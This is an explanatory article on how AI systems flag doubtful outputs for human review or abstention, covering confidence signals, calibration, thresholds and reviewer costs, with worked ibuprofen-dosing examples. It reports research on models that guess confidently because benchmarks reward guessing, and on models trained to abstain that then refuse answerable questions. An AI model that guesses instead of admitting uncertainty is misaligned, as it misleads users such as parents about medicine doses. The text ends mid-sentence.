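# Flagging unacceptable AI outputs for human review, and the effect on user trust

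## What flagging an output for a human involves

An AI system flags an output by marking it as possibly unacceptable. The output can be an answer in a chat, a suggested diagnosis, a reading of a scan or an action such as deleting a file. Many such systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to generate new text. LLMs make mistakes, sometimes produce material that could hurt someone, and generate far more text than people could read. Flagging directs people's limited attention to the outputs that seem to need it most. A checker, which may be a separate program or the same model in another role, examines each output and marks the suspicious ones for different treatment.

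### A dose question, step by step

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid ibuprofen to give a toddler who weighs 26 pounds. The model drafts an answer of 5 milliliters, which is the usual dose of children's syrup. But American pharmacies also sell infant drops at twice the concentration, and 5 milliliters of those would be a double dose. The parent has not said which product they have.

Before the parent sees the draft, the checking step gives it a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that it is unacceptable. The system flags any output that scores above a threshold, which the designers set at 0.2 for medicine doses, so it flags this draft if the score is 0.3. The score's usefulness depends on its calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. If the calibration is good, about three in ten drafts with a score of 0.3 will turn out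 to be unacceptable.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for AI agents doing office work. After the agent finishes the job, a threshold rule uses a signal, such as the agent's stated confidence, to either accept the work or send it to a person. The score here measures confidence, while the one above measures doubt, so work with a low score goes to a person. Both conventions are common.

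Some flags don't need a score. In a Utah pilot, an AI system from Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce lists its "hard stops". Patients go straight to a clinician if they show signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe adverse effects, or if they ask for a human. These rules have nothing to tune, but software still has to detect signs such as mania.

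The system then delivers unflagged drafts as they are and has four options for flagged ones. It can deliver the draft with a warning ("check the strength on the label first"). It can abstain, which means giving the user no answer because the answer might be wrong or harmful, and perhaps suggest calling a pharmacist. It can block the draft automatically, without a human decision, and have the model try again, this time asking which bottle the parent has. Or it can escalate the case, which means passing it to a reviewer, a person who decides what to do.

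These routes overlap. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention in LLMs, Wen, Yao and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum that includes cautious answers with a disclaimer. For the parent, a hedged answer is very different from complete abstention because it still contains a dose to measure out. Wen and colleagues also argue that abstaining need not end the conversation. The model can ask the user a question, which is plainly the best outcome in the ibuprofen case.

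One system can use several routes. Doctronic, a health technology company, has an agreement with Utah that lets its AI renew existing prescriptions for common drugs. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI abstains if it cannot match the name on the pill bottle to the patient, telling the patient that it cannot help and giving a technical support address. If a prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a licensed provider. This difference makes sense because a physician can settle which dose is current but has no special skill in reading a blurred label.

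### Wrong, and harmful even if right

An output can be unacceptable because it is wrong, as the ibuprofen draft may be, or because it could cause harm. If another user who has just written about wanting to die asks how much of a drug would be fatal, an accurate answer is dangerous, and checking it against a pharmacology textbook would not reveal the problem.

A measure of the model's confidence therefore cannot do both jobs. In the framework of Wen and colleagues, the system scores three things from 0 to 1: whether the question *x* can be answered at all, *a(x)*; how confident the model is in its draft answer *y*, *c(x, y)*; and how well the question and answer fit human values, *h(x, y)*. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and delivers the draft if all three are 1. For everything in between, the designer picks a rule for combining the scores, such as a weighted average or a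 set of thresholds. The ibuprofen question scores low on *a* because the parent didn't give the medicine's strength. The question about a fatal amount may score high on *a* and *c* and fail only on *h*.

The second kind of fault includes more than dangerous outputs. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients about their symptoms. A separate guardrail program checks every reply and can remove any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. The AI may not give even correct advice on its own, because a licensed professional has to be accountable for it.

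### Who reviews, and when

After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case summary and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads them alongside the full transcript, edits them as needed, and either authorizes the message or follows up with the patient directly. The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview, which makes the arrangement affordable, but the patient has to wait for this review before receiving any advice.

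Review can also come after a decision takes effect, and the Doctronic agreement shifts to this kind of review in stages. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal decision before anything goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision afterwards, and from then on they check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. Legion's pilot follows a similar plan, but physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 for it to pass those stages. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase about three months after launch, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request, according to an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

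Review before delivery can prevent harm. By the time of a later review, the toddler has already had the ibuprofen, though the review can still correct a record, warn a patient or lead the company to change the system. Later review has the advantages of speed and of including cases that nobody flagged. A physician who sees only escalated cases will never learn what the checking step missed, but a random sample of all renewals can reveal some of it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, similarly distinguishes a reviewer who stands in the path of each output ("in the loop") from a supervisor who watches overall behavior ("on the loop"). It adds that an escalation path should specify its triggers, who receives the case and how fast they must respond, and that someone should have the formal right to refuse, change or replace the output.

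The reviewer may be the user, a professional, or a member of the provider's staff. The user is the reviewer when a coding assistant asks permission before running a command, or when the chatbot asks the parent to confirm the label. Professional reviewers include physicians and pharmacists. The provider's staff work for the company that runs the system and apply its rules, as content moderators do. These groups can overlap. In Utah, for example, pharmacists can send any AI renewal they doubt to a physician who works with Doctronic.

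Possible reviewers know different things. The parent can read the bottle but probably needs a pharmacist to judge the dose, and the pharmacist can't see the bottle. A moderator may know neither the medicine nor the dose, yet be the right person to decide whether a conversation about fatal amounts calls for action. Flagging a case for human review therefore accomplishes little if it goes to the wrong person. Even the right reviewer can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests for approval pile up.

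### Counting the mistakes

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 drafts about medicine doses are unacceptable. The same arithmetic applies to any flagging system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 60 acceptable drafts the system flagged are false positives. The 10 unacceptable drafts it let through are false negatives. The base rate, the share of all outputs that are unacceptable, is 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are unacceptable, is 40 in 100, or 40 percent. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers without abstaining or escalating. If it abstains or escalates every time it flags a draft, coverage is 90 percent.

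Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the model improves until only 5 drafts in 1,000 are bad, while the checking step still catches four in five of the bad drafts and wrongly flags about 6 percent of the good ones. It now flags 4 bad drafts and about 63 good ones. Precision has dropped from 40 percent to 6 because there are fewer bad drafts to catch, and a reviewer who opens a flagged case will nearly always find nothing wrong with it.

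Research papers differ in what they count as a positive or an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation shared between models and people, counts a "positive" when the system trusts the model, so a false positive is a model error that the system failed to flag. Wen and colleagues judge an abstention by whether the question deserved an answer, so abstaining on an answerable question lowers their precision figure even when the withheld draft was wrong.

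### Trust and reliance

Flagging also changes how people treat the outputs they do receive. Trust is a user's belief that the system will perform well, and reliance is whether the user follows the output, checks it or ignores it. The distinction goes back to research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, a review that shaped much of the later work, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and note that other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a parent using a chatbot at two in the morning may have little faith in it but follow it anyway because nobody else is awake.

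Lee and See argue against maximizing trust in a system by describing two kinds of failure, one from too much trust and the other from too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

The goal is reliance that matches the system's accuracy, which researchers call appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) divide failures into over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to lawyers using AI and measures it with two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates are necessary because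 a user who accepts everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, yet their overall results may look excellent if the system is accurate. Raees and Papangelis don't consider this appropriate reliance, since the user is going along with the machine and has no way to tell its good advice from its bad.

The right level of trust also varies across the things a system does. A chatbot may be very good at explaining what ibuprofen is for and poor at noticing that a question leaves out the medicine's strength. When a person's trust follows such differences, Lee and See call it functional specificity. A well-placed warning can help by showing the parent which answer to check. A missing warning is harder to interpret, because the answer may be sound or may be one of the 10 in the table that the checking step missed.

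### The trade-off

Flagging fewer outputs exposes users to more of the system's errors, but flagging more means they lose answers, time and patience. Moving the threshold trades one problem for the other, and only a better checking step can reduce both at once.

Suppose the designers of the dose chatbot lower the threshold so that it flags 300 of the 1,000 drafts, including 48 of the 50 bad ones. Only 2 bad drafts now reach users without review, down from 10. To catch 8 more bad drafts, the system also holds back 192 more acceptable answers. If it abstains on them, 192 more parents get no answer even though an acceptable one was ready. If it escalates them, those parents have to wait, and reviewers have to read three times as many cases.

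Even the gain in safety depends on who reads them. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the whole arrangement as

*R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h*

where *c* is coverage, *a* is the share of unreviewed outputs that are right, and *a_h* is the share of escalated cases that the review process gets right. If reviewers settle 99 percent of their cases correctly, lowering the threshold raises the number of good outcomes per 1,000 from 989 to 995. With reviewers who are right 95 percent of the time, it falls from 985 to 983, because their own mistakes on the extra cases outnumber the errors they catch. Real reviewers will not have one fixed rate either: Chatrath and colleagues note that escalated cases are not a random sample, and that the hardest ones may be overrepresented among them. So the right threshold depends on the reviewers as well as on what an error costs compared with a needless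 review, and a double dose for a toddler costs a great deal more than a pharmacist's two minutes.

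## How a system estimates that an output is wrong or harmful

A designer could produce a score like the ibuprofen draft's 0.3 in several ways. Four signals come from the model that wrote the draft: the probabilities it computes for each word, the confidence it states, the agreement among its repeated answers, and the length of its reasoning. The designer can use all four to estimate whether an answer is wrong. Detecting harm usually requires a separate classifier or fixed rules, either of which can also check facts.

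### Token probabilities and stated confidence

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. A checker can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a single figure. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use the geometric mean,

*(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)*

which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, it comes to about 0.76.

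This signal takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. But it measures how predictable the wording is. "5 milliliters" and "one teaspoon" are the same dose, but the model splits probability between them, so either one can look uncertain even when the amount is not in doubt. One variant avoids this problem by showing the model its own draft, asking whether it is true, and measuring the probability of the token "True".

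Many companies also don't release these probabilities. Zong and colleagues could compute the measure for Meta's Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even when the probabilities are available, later training can make them less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after its first training on large amounts of text, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred outputs.

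The system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. This method can be used with any chatbot, and sometimes it works well. On PopQA, a set of factual questions with many obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini got 53 percent of its answers wrong when it answered nearly every question. When Zong and colleagues kept only the 56 percent of answers with the highest stated confidence, 32 percent of those were wrong. For Llama 3 8B, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than token probabilities did.

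A model's stated confidence can be unreliable because it is generated text, and the model may not have been trained to make it accurate. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a common method that rewards only correct answers. The model's average stated confidence was 1.00 on a set of questions it got right and 0.98 on a set it got wrong.

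### Agreement among repeated answers

An LLM usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the model has learned a fact well, the answers should mostly agree. A checker can therefore sample several answers, group them by meaning and measure how widely they are spread across the groups. Typically, a second model call puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.

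Suppose the dose chatbot drafts ten answers to the parent's question.

| Meaning | Drafts | Share *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mL (including "one teaspoon") | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| 2.5 mL | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| 4 mL | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.295 |

The total in the last column is the entropy, in bits. Researchers call it semantic entropy because it measures variation in meaning. It would be 0 if all ten drafts gave the same dose and 3.32 if they gave ten different ones. Without the grouping step, ten drafts in ten different wordings would score 3.32 even if all of them recommended 5 milliliters. The drafts in this example disagree because the question doesn't say which bottle the parent has, and 2.5 milliliters is the equivalent dose of the stronger infant drops.

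Generating ten drafts takes ten times as much computation as generating one, plus the comparisons. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a version that needs only two. The model answers twice, then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the user the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The test used 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated by subtraction from the scores in the paper.

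| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every 100 questions Gemini 3 Pro answered, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Losing those right answers is worthwhile for questions about medicine doses, but perhaps not for trivia.

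Checking for agreement fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, which a check for agreement would easily catch. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It always answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. Answers that fall into two groups have an entropy of at most 1 bit, so these ten wrong answers would look more trustworthy than the ibuprofen drafts.

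### Length of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and they tend to write more when a problem is hard for them. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses the number of tokens in an output as a measure of doubt. To escalate 10 percent of questions, the system picks the 10 percent with the longest outputs.

Zellinger and Thomson tested whether long outputs could flag likely errors, using 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Qwen3 235B got about 3 percent wrong. Escalating the 7.5 percent of questions with the longest outputs brought the error rate on the rest below 1 percent, though this result rests on only about 15 mistakes. DeepSeek R1 went from 94 to 97 percent right when the system escalated 20 percent of questions. OpenAI's o3 did not improve at all, possibly because of how OpenAI optimizes its reasoning, Zellinger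 and Thomson suggest. Designers therefore can't assume that output length will help identify errors in a new model.

Long reasoning is a sign of a hard question and doesn't cause errors. Making a model reason longer about a given question tends to improve its answer, so cutting the reasoning short would lower the doubt scores but make the answers worse.

Reasoning is also slow. Qwen3 took about two minutes per problem, and the length of its reasoning is known only at the end. Zellinger and Thomson put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front. It drafts an answer to every question, then checks the draft by the probability it gives to "True". If the probability is high, it answers the question itself. If the probability is middling, the question goes to the reasoning model, and if it is low, the question goes straight to a person. When the fast model handled 60 percent of questions by itself,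 the version with DeepSeek R1 took 37 percent less time and cost 46 percent less. However, average accuracy on the questions it kept fell from 96 to 91 percent, a large loss for a system meant to prevent errors.

### Classifiers, graders and fixed rules

None of these signals would stop the correct answer to the question about a fatal amount, but a classifier might. A classifier is a program that has learned from labeled examples to sort text into categories. From the user's message and the draft, it computes the probability that the exchange belongs to a category such as self-harm. Some coding tools apply a classifier to an agent's proposed actions. Classifiers can miss harmful text worded differently from their examples, and they can flag a question from a nurse who needs to know about overdoses for work.

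Some classifiers work without reading the finished output. Wen and colleagues describe some that screen the question before the model answers. Others use the numbers the model computes while processing text to predict whether its answer will be right. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside companies often lack.

A grading model compares the draft with evidence. The system in *Knowing When Not to Answer* by Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) has an LLM break a scientific claim into separate conditions and mark the critical ones. A smaller model then scores how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition. Under fixed rules, the system labels the claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, supported only if the evidence supports every critical condition, and "not enough information" otherwise.

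For the ibuprofen draft, the conditions might be that the child weighs 26 pounds, that 5 milliliters of children's syrup is the right dose for that weight, and that the bottle contains children's syrup. The conversation supports the first condition and a drug reference supports the second. Nothing supports the third, so the system would not approve the draft, however confident the model was. But the draft would pass if the LLM left the third condition off the list. A grader can also misjudge the evidence, and a grader built on the same model that wrote the draft may well make the same mistakes.

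Fixed rules check particular features of a case and return yes or no, as Legion's hard stops for psychiatric prescriptions do. Rules are predictable and easy to audit, but they cover only what their writers foresaw. A rule that caps a toddler's dose at 5 milliliters would pass the draft whichever bottle the parent has. A rule that flags the word "overdose" would catch a parent's question about how to avoid one but miss a question about "how much would be too much".

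### Calibration and ranking quality

A score can be good in two ways. It can be well calibrated, meaning that confidence matches accuracy, and it can rank well, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the values are.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts *n* answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. For each bin *m*, containing *n_m* answers, the tester takes the gap between the share of right answers, *acc_m*, and the average confidence, *conf_m*. ECE is the weighted average of these gaps:

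*ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|*

Zero is perfect. Ranking quality has its own measure, AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

*AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)*

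A score that ranks perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has 0.5.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, with a confidence of 0.99 for each right answer and 0.95 for each wrong one. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But all ten answers fall in the top confidence bin, where average confidence is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.6, so ECE is 0.374, a very poor score. A second model also gets six of ten right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

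Ranking matters more than calibration for choosing which cases to flag. The designers of the first model could test it, find that a score of 0.97 separates right outputs from wrong ones, and set the threshold there. Someone who trusted the scores and flagged everything below 0.9 would catch none of the wrong ones. Calibration matters most when people read the score itself, or when a designer has no test data for choosing a threshold.

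This split between calibration and ranking also appears in real training methods. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method that rewards calibration directly and with their own method, which rewards correct ranking. On question sets like those used in training, the calibration method had the lower expected calibration error, 0.05 compared with 0.24. Yet among the tenth of answers with the highest confidence, it got 53.5 percent right, while the ranking method got 66 percent. They also tried a standard remedy for overconfidence, shrinking a model's scores toward more modest values. Such rescaling cannot repair poor ranking because it keeps the answers in the same order, and the system selected answers no better than before.

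### Why models guess

Some errors begin in the first stage of training. A model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from other facts, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is roughly at least the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong.

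That explains why a model lacks the answer, but not why it guesses instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5 mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

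Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t / (1 − t)* points, a model with probability *p* of being right expects

*p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)*

from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 75 percent confidence, a wrong answer costs three points.

The results of the agreement test above are consistent with this argument. Under ordinary grading, the two-answer check lowered all four models' scores because it removed some right answers and the models got no credit for avoiding wrong ones. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check helped at every penalty tested. This shows that caution lowers scores under ordinary grading, but not how much of today's guessing comes from grading, since nobody in the study trained a model under the new rules. Kalai and colleagues also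 concede that real users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be.

### How far current models differ

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that does penalize wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. On the current version, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4 percent of the questions it fails to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

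The company calls this figure the hallucination rate and defines it as

*incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)*

Gemini 4 Argon's 4 percent means that when the model failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 4 percent of the time and otherwise gave a partial answer or none. The calculation excludes correct answers, including lucky guesses, so the figure is not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

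A model with high accuracy can therefore have a high rate and still make few mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the page, 8 percent. A model that got 10 questions in 100 right and 8 wrong would have a similar rate, about 9 percent, but nearly half of its answers would be false.

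The rate measures whether a model holds back when it doesn't know, and it is 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and more than 50 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A model can evidently know a great deal and still have a strong tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the first version came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The newer version drops questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

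### Training and prompting models to abstain

Developers can train a model on examples in which "I don't know" replaces its wrong answers. Wen and colleagues report that this improves abstention but can also make models refuse questions they could have answered. Luo and colleagues' ranking method instead trains the model's stated confidence. It rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, and both the reward and the penalty grow with the answer's confidence relative to others in the same batch. Accuracy among the most confident tenth of answers rose from 46 percent in the untrained model to 66 percent on familiar kinds of question, but only from 59 to 62 percent on unfamiliar kinds.

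Zong and colleagues change only the prompt. Their method, I-CALM, asks the model to state its confidence and tells it the payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56 percent of the PopQA questions, and 36 percent of its answers were wrong, down from 53 percent. They then made the model guess on the questions it had declined. Counting those guesses, declining had avoided 64 percent of its wrong answers while keeping 81 percent of its right ones.

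A plain threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini, with 32 percent of answers wrong at the same coverage. I-CALM did narrowly better than the threshold on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better on Llama 3 8B, where 52 percent of answers were wrong, compared with 57 percent for the threshold. Only telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had erratic results, with GPT-5 mini answering 29 percent of the questions and Llama 3 8B answering 0.2 percent.

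The models don't seem to use the point values to work out when to answer. Under I-CALM's scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70 percent, so a calibrated model that answered only then would get at most 30 percent of its answers wrong. Without the five principles, GPT-5 mini got about 42 percent wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 barely changed that figure, though the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99 percent sure. Offering 40 points for abstaining cut the errors to about 29 percent, but a right answer still earned only 1 point, so the model should have stopped answering altogether.

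All these tests use questions that have an answer, but the ibuprofen question, as the parent asked it, doesn't have one. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers unanswerable questions like this. Its main finding is its subtitle, "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions".

### Confident errors

A threshold on confidence catches an error only if the model's confidence is low. A model can also be confident in a wrong answer, for example when its training text repeats a popular misconception or when it represents a problem badly. LLMs process "DEEPSEEK" as a few chunks rather than as eight letters, which makes counting the Ds difficult. Asking the model again doesn't help much with such errors. Gemini 3 Pro still got 9 percent of the SimpleQA questions wrong after the two-answer check, each time with two answers that it judged consistent.

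Offering the model credit for abstaining doesn't remove them either. In the same study, Kalai and colleagues told the four models that abstaining would earn 75 percent of the credit for a right answer in one run and 90 percent in another. These offers create the same incentives as deducting three or nine points, respectively, for a wrong answer. With those penalties and without the agreement check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

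Luo and colleagues found the same limit with medical licensing exam questions. They wanted each model to answer as many questions as it could while keeping 75 percent accuracy. The model trained only for correct answers could not reach that accuracy at any confidence threshold. The model trained for ranking reached 79 percent, but only at the maximum stated confidence of 1.0, where it answered 3 percent of the 1,273 questions, or about 38. About eight of those answers were still wrong. Catching them would require something other than the model's own confidence, such as a check against a medical reference or a physician who reads a random sample of its answers.

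## Where to set the threshold for flagging

The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost, what the alternatives cost and how many cases reviewers can read.

### Chow's rule

In pattern recognition, where programs sort inputs such as scanned letters into classes, a program can reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it. C. K. Chow described the best rule for doing so in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, put it, the program should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If *p* is the chance that an output is bad, *L* the loss if the system delivers a bad one and *r* the cost of abstaining, delivery costs *pL* on average. The system should therefore abstain when

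*p > r / L*

If a bad dose does 100 units of harm and an unanswered question does 10, the threshold is 0.1. The formula also gives the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. The dose chatbot's threshold of 0.2 would be right only if a bad dose were five times as harmful as no answer, and that ratio seems far too low for a toddler's medicine.

The rule makes sense only if abstaining is worse than a right answer and better than a wrong one, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains. For a yes-or-no question where abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the program answers yes when the chance of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and abstains otherwise. It therefore doesn't need exact probabilities everywhere. Chances of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to the same answer, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020)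 points out.

The probabilities have to be accurate near the cut-off, and real scores often aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A designer therefore can't simply use a model's stated confidence as the probability.

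### Adding a reviewer

Chow's rule has two options, but a system with reviewers has three. Let *c* be the cost of a review and *k* the share of bad outputs that a reviewer lets through. The expected costs are:

- deliver: *pL*
- escalate: *c + kpL*
- abstain: *r*

Escalating has a lower expected loss than delivering when *p* exceeds *c / (L(1 − k))*, and abstaining has a lower expected loss than escalating when *p* exceeds *(r − c) / (kL)*. With *L* = 100, *c* = 2, *k* = 0.3 and *r* = 10, the system should deliver drafts with less than about a 2.9 percent chance of being bad, escalate those between 2.9 and 26.7 percent, and abstain above that.

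For the ibuprofen draft, with its score of 0.3, delivery would cost 30 units, escalation 11 and abstention 10. It may seem odd to keep the most doubtful drafts away from the reviewer, but a reviewer who misses three in ten bad drafts will approve many of them if enough arrive. The cut-offs move as reviewers get worse:

| Share of bad outputs the reviewer misses (*k*) | Deliver below | Abstain above |
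|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | never |
| 10% | 2.2% | 80.0% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| 70% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| 80% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The range for escalation shrinks from both ends and disappears when *k* reaches *1 − c/r*, which is 0.8 here. With reviewers that poor, the system reverts to Chow's rule.

The model is crude. It uses the same *k* for every reviewer and case, though reviewers differ in skill, and it ignores good drafts that reviewers wrongly reject. It also requires measuring all losses in one unit, and there is no obvious way to weigh a poisoned child against a pharmacist's time.

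Even a rough estimate of how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm can settle some choices, though. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines AI overseers, models that check other models' work. When the overseer was given a detailed record of how the work was done, its rate of missed errors fell from 1.4 percent to zero, but its rate of false alarms rose from 39 to 60 percent. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms, so the stricter overseer is worth using only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Few systems produce flawed work half the time. If only 5 percent of items were flawed, a missed error would have to be about 285 times as harmful.

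A designer can also ask whether to bother with a threshold at all. *DATUM* (2026), which presents a system for checking LLMs' spatial reasoning, compares automated checking with having people review everything. Leaving aside the price of running the model, and counting in units of one review, the average cost per case is

*share flagged + (L / c) × share missed*

while reviewing everything costs 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 dose drafts, the checking step flagged 100 and missed 10 bad ones, so its cost is 0.1 + 0.01 × *L/c*. That reaches 1 when a missed bad dose costs as much as 90 reviews. Above that, and with reviewers who make no mistakes, a pharmacist should read every draft.

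### The risk-coverage curve

A designer who can't quantify the harm from errors can set a target instead, such as "at most 5 percent of delivered answers may be wrong", and use a risk-coverage curve to choose a threshold that meets it. To draw the curve, the designer runs the system on cases with known answers, tightens the threshold step by step, and at each step plots risk (the share of delivered answers that are wrong) against coverage (the share of all answers that are delivered).

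*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the numbers for a program that assigns each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. The risk column is calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The program is weak, but its confidence is informative. A hospital that could tolerate a 7 percent error rate could automate 3 percent of the cases and would have to give the rest to staff.

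There are three ways to choose a point on such a curve: assign a penalty to abstaining, cap the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which delivers an answer when its expected loss is below a cut-off, and that only the cut-off differs. A company can therefore use the same scoring system whether it starts from an error target or from staffing levels.

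The area under the curve summarizes a score's performance across all thresholds, and lower is better. Luo and colleagues designed their ranking method to reduce this area. But a single figure can hide how the score performs at the thresholds that matter. The hospital program's performance at 80 percent coverage is irrelevant to anyone who would never accept a 60 percent error rate.

### Getting a guarantee from labeled cases

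A risk-coverage curve comes from a sample, and the designer may simply have been lucky with it. Statistical methods can allow for that luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that works with any doubt score:
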